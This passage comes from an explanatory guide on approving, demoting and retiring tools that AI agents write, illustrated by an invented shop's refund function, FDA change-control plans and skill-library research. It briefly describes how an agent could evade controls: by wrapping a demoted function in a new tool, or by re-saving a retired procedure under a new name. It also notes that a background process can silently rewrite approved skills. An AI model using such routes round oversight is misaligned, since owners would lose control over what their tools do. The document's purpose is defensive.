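A tool may have to go back a stage even if it has never failed. When the manager of the invented shop approved the refund function, the evidence came from one version of the code, called by one agent running on one model, with certain permissions and data from certain carriers. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply.

### What an approval covers

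The shop already refuses to run code whose fingerprint differs from the approved version's, but a function can also behave differently when a library it relies on changes, as happened to three of the tools that Chen and colleagues followed. The approval record should therefore also hold fingerprints of the function's dependencies (the exact versions of the other software it needs), its contract, its account's permissions and the list of agents that may call it. It should name the model behind the agent and list the fields and data types that each carrier sends. These entries should be separate, because a single combined fingerprint wouldn't show which item had changed.

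Some changes leave every entry the same. The carrier with the pickup points changed what it meant by "delivered" but kept the word, and a company that hosts a model can change the model without renaming it. Only test calls with known answers and monitoring of results can catch such changes.

A fingerprint also protects nothing unless the software acts on it. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, Hermes keeps a ledger with a SHA-256 fingerprint of each skill file before and after every change. The ledger is useful for undoing a single edit, but it never blocks edits, even when Hermes can't write the entry. A background process can rewrite any skill, including one that a person wrote. "Pinning" a skill stops the agent from deleting it but not from editing it. An owner may therefore be running a skill whose text has changed since they read and approved it.

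### Where each change sends the tool

The table gives a reasonable default for a tool in automatic use. A tool already at an earlier stage than the one listed stays there.

| Change | Where the tool restarts | Evidence that carries over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the code | Tests, then a dry run | The test cases, and as much of the old record as a replay supports | Every plan that differs from the old version's |
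| A new model runs the agent; the tool is ordinary code | Probation | Results on whether the code works | When the agent calls the tool, and with what inputs |
| A new model runs the agent; the tool is written instructions | Dry run | The test cases | What the new model does with the instructions |
| A data source changes | Dry run, for calls that use that source | The record for other sources | Accuracy on the new data |
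| A new agent calls the tool, or uses it in a new field | Dry run, for the new use | Tests for crashes and double payments | The error rate on the new requests |
| Another tool calls it | The outer tool starts as a candidate | The inner tool's record for direct calls | The combined result |
| The account gains permissions | Approved use | Results on the old job | What the tool does with its new rights |

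After an edit, the old record isn't necessarily worthless. During 25 days of probation the function made 1,500 payments, and the software saved the data behind each one. The shop can replay all 1,500 through the new version without paying anybody. The new version can be wrong on a request only if the old one was wrong too or if the two disagree, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d,

where p is a version's error rate and d is the share of requests on which their plans differ. If all 1,500 plans match, the rule of three puts d at no more than 0.2%. With 300 clean audits behind the old version, its error rate is at most 1%, and the new version's is at most 1.2%. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%. The agent must not have seen the saved requests while editing, and the method fails if the new code reads a field that nobody saved.

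A new model may wrongly call a stored function for a broken lamp or give it the wrong order number, even though the function itself hasn't changed. The shop should rerun the test cases for when the agent should and shouldn't call the function, and go back to having clerks approve the larger refunds until new audits find no problems.

If a carrier announces a new data format, the shop can shadow-run the function on the new data before the switch. Some expected answers in the regression tests may also need correcting. If the repair changes code shared with other carriers, it counts as an edit for all of them.

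A tool that hasn't changed can still fail when it is put to a new use, as when an agent used its tool for removing personal data from customer records to process medical records. Suppose the shop lets its sales agent call the refund function to placate customers who threaten to leave. Those customers may have a different mix of complaints, so the error rate measured at the support desk is a poor guide to how often the function will make errors with them. The safe arrangement is to list the permitted callers and give each one a separate deployment stage.

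Agents also build new tools out of old ones. For example, an outer tool might call the refund function and then send a 10-euro voucher. If each step fails 1% of the time, the outer tool can fail up to 2% of the time. It should never have more autonomy than the least trusted tool inside it, or an agent could get round a demotion by wrapping the demoted function in a new tool. Its approval should also include the inner tool's fingerprint, so that a change to the inner tool demotes both. One edit to a widely shared function can then demote dozens of tools at once, which is a good reason to edit such functions rarely.

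### The agent adds damaged goods

Suppose a customer reports during probation that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent edits the refund function to cover damaged goods. The new branch uses a language model to judge from the customer's message and photograph whether the damage looks real, and refunds the item's price.

The code's fingerprint no longer matches, so the software stops the automatic payments. A reviewer then finds that the function also needs a new permission, to open attachments, and that a typical refund might be 150 euros instead of 12. The contract allows refunds only for late parcels. The person requesting the refund now supplies the evidence, which used to come from the carrier.

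One old test also fails, because it checks that the function does not pay for a damaged item that arrived on time. Before anyone changes that test, the manager has to decide whether the shop should refund damaged items automatically.

Staff also need to change the idempotency key in the payment code they wrote, because it includes the words "late delivery". Otherwise, a customer whose lamp arrived both late and broken would get only one of the two refunds, because the second would look like a repeat.

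The shop would do better to reject the edit and have the agent write a separate tool. The late-parcel function then keeps its code and record and stays on probation, while the damage function starts as a candidate. If the shop gets ten damage claims a day, a shadow run of 1,000 requests would take 100 days, and 300 audits would take 30 days even if the auditor checked every payment, so clerks may well keep approving these refunds permanently.

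If everything stayed in one function and the replay showed no differences, the manager could quickly return the late-parcel branch to probation and hold the damage branch back. But every later edit to the damage branch would stop the late-parcel refunds again.

### Approving changes in advance

If adding a public holiday to the delivery calendar required another shadow run, staff might put off the correction and leave the function wrong. The manager can instead approve some kinds of change in advance.

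Medical software has the most developed version of this idea. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in an application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

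- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states whether software or a person will make the change, whether every device will get it, and how often changes will come.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
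- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This rule keeps a manufacturer from repeating a test until the change passes by chance.

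A plan can't include changes to what the device is for. The FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions a device covers are too hard to judge beforehand, although it may accept narrower changes, such as retraining a version for a particular group of existing patients. A significant change that the plan doesn't list will probably need a new application, and so will a listed change that the manufacturer makes by a different method. Changing the plan generally needs one too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes by itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

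A plan for the refund function could be much shorter.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New date formats from carriers the function already handles; updates to the holiday calendar |
| Test | Pass all regression tests and a new set of held-out cases; on the 1,500 saved payments, change no plan except for the carrier or dates concerned |
| After a failure | Record it and keep the old version |
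| Possible harm | Wrong refunds of up to 20 euros each and 800 euros a day |
| Outside the plan | New reasons for a refund, higher limits, new permissions, and any change to the tests or to this plan |

The FDA has manufacturers compare each new version of a device with the original as well as with the previous version. The shop should do the same, because if each version may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, ten permitted changes could add two points to the error rate without any one of them looking serious.

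The shop has no regulator to read its plan, so whoever checks the figures for a promotion should check the plan too. This is because a manager who is tired of signing for small edits may be tempted to write a broad plan.

### Tools that change too often

One objection is that nobody can list next month's edits for an agent that continually improves its tools. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, but such an agent may make a different kind every week.

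The FDA faces a similar problem with generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, asked for comments on how to regulate these devices but set no policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists what can change after release, including the model, the prompts, the guardrails and the user interface. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that an outside company that supplies the model may make some of these changes. The FDA is considering approaches that range from having manufacturers record a change in their own files to requiring FDA authorisation before each change. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that performance may drift even without a distinct change.

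Stored code is easier to control than that, because it changes only when somebody edits it. The agent can propose edits at any time, and the shop can install them once a month as a single new version with one set of tests. The plan can also define permitted edits by their effect. For example, it could allow any edit that speeds up the function without changing any of the plans in the replay.

These measures won't help if the tool's answers really have to change every week. At 12 audits a day, each version would get only 84 audits before the next replaced it. Even if all 84 were clean, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3.5%, so the shop could never confirm that a version met its 1% standard. The objection is right that such a tool can't complete the process. But that is a reason to keep clerks approving its calls, because skipping the process wouldn't make the tool more reliable.

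A more permissive approach is to accept weaker evidence before release and monitor more closely afterwards. The FDA is considering this for generative AI, although Lenz, who advises on medical device regulation, says the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. The approach seems reasonable for a tool that issues 12-euro refunds under a daily cap, but it would be reckless for one that deletes customer accounts.

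### Retiring a tool

An unused tool still has its permissions, while the evidence for it gets older. Li writes that skill libraries go stale as tasks, tools and models change, and that researchers have reported libraries collapsing after maintenance stops.

Hermes has a curator that archives skills after 30 days without use by default, although another passage of the documentation gives 90 days. The curator normally runs once a week when the agent is idle. It manages skills that the background process created and any others that the user hands over, but skips pinned skills and any that a scheduled job references. It never deletes anything automatically.

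Archiving unused tools is a good way to tidy up, but disuse is a poor measure of value. A function for Christmas delivery delays would be archived every January, while a faulty refund function with 200 calls a day would stay. Li cites a benchmark in which agents used their skills often but gained little from them. Hermes also activates a restored skill at once. In the shop, a function that returns after eleven months should pass its regression tests and a new shadow run before it goes back into use, because the carriers may have changed their data.

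Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, retire skills by their results. Each skill has a usefulness score u, which the system updates from r, the average result on recent tasks that used the skill:

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r.

A skill goes to a "graveyard" if its score falls too low or if it has collected more negative votes than positive ones from the model that maintains the library. No new skill may take a retired skill's name. On spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy was 56.5% with the full system, 50.4% without the graveyard, and 42.5% without the check that a changed library scores better than the old one. In a separate run with a smaller model, adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy at 17.5%. It rose to 30.0% after the next round, in which the system added two skills and marked down four.

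The ban covers only names, so an agent could save the same faulty procedure under another name. Banning the code's fingerprint would help little more, because adding a single space changes the fingerprint. The shop should keep the cases that led to a tool's retirement and test any candidate that does the same job against them.

SELM's score has another weakness, which Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove. A skill that agents use on hard tasks looks bad, and a useless one looks good if agents always use it beside a good one. Their system, TrackRL, runs a small experiment instead. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the software gives or withholds each relevant skill at random. The difference in success rate estimates the skill's benefit b. After at least ten such comparisons, the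 system removes the skill as harmful if

b + 2 × SE(b) < 0,

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Even an optimistic reading of the evidence must therefore show harm. One skill went when its estimated benefit reached −0.11. Because the model is learning all the while, older comparisons count for less, losing half their weight in about 34 training steps. A separate rule retires skills that the model no longer needs.

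Zhu and colleagues let skills into a library but never removed any. On household tasks in a text game, the success rate fell from 78.1% to 71.9% in tests with the skills, and from 72.7% to 53.1% in tests without them. With 128 games in each test, the smaller drop could easily be luck, but the larger one is hard to explain that way. The researchers suggest that the model had come to rely on the skills. The result applies to a model that trains while it uses its library, and most companies' agents run on models that the companies don't train.

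The shop should stop a refund function from paying if it is probably making things worse, and keep it stopped while somebody investigates. This reverses the burden of proof in TrackRL, which keeps a skill unless there is strong evidence that it does harm. For example, TrackRL keeps a skill with an estimated benefit of −5 points and a standard error of 4, because the estimate plus two standard errors is +3. That rule suits a line of advice in a game but is too lenient for payments.

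When the shop retires the function, it should first look for other tools that call the function and give them a replacement. It should then withdraw the function's access to the payment system and remove it from the agent's list. The shop should keep the code and the log, since a customer may dispute a refund months later.
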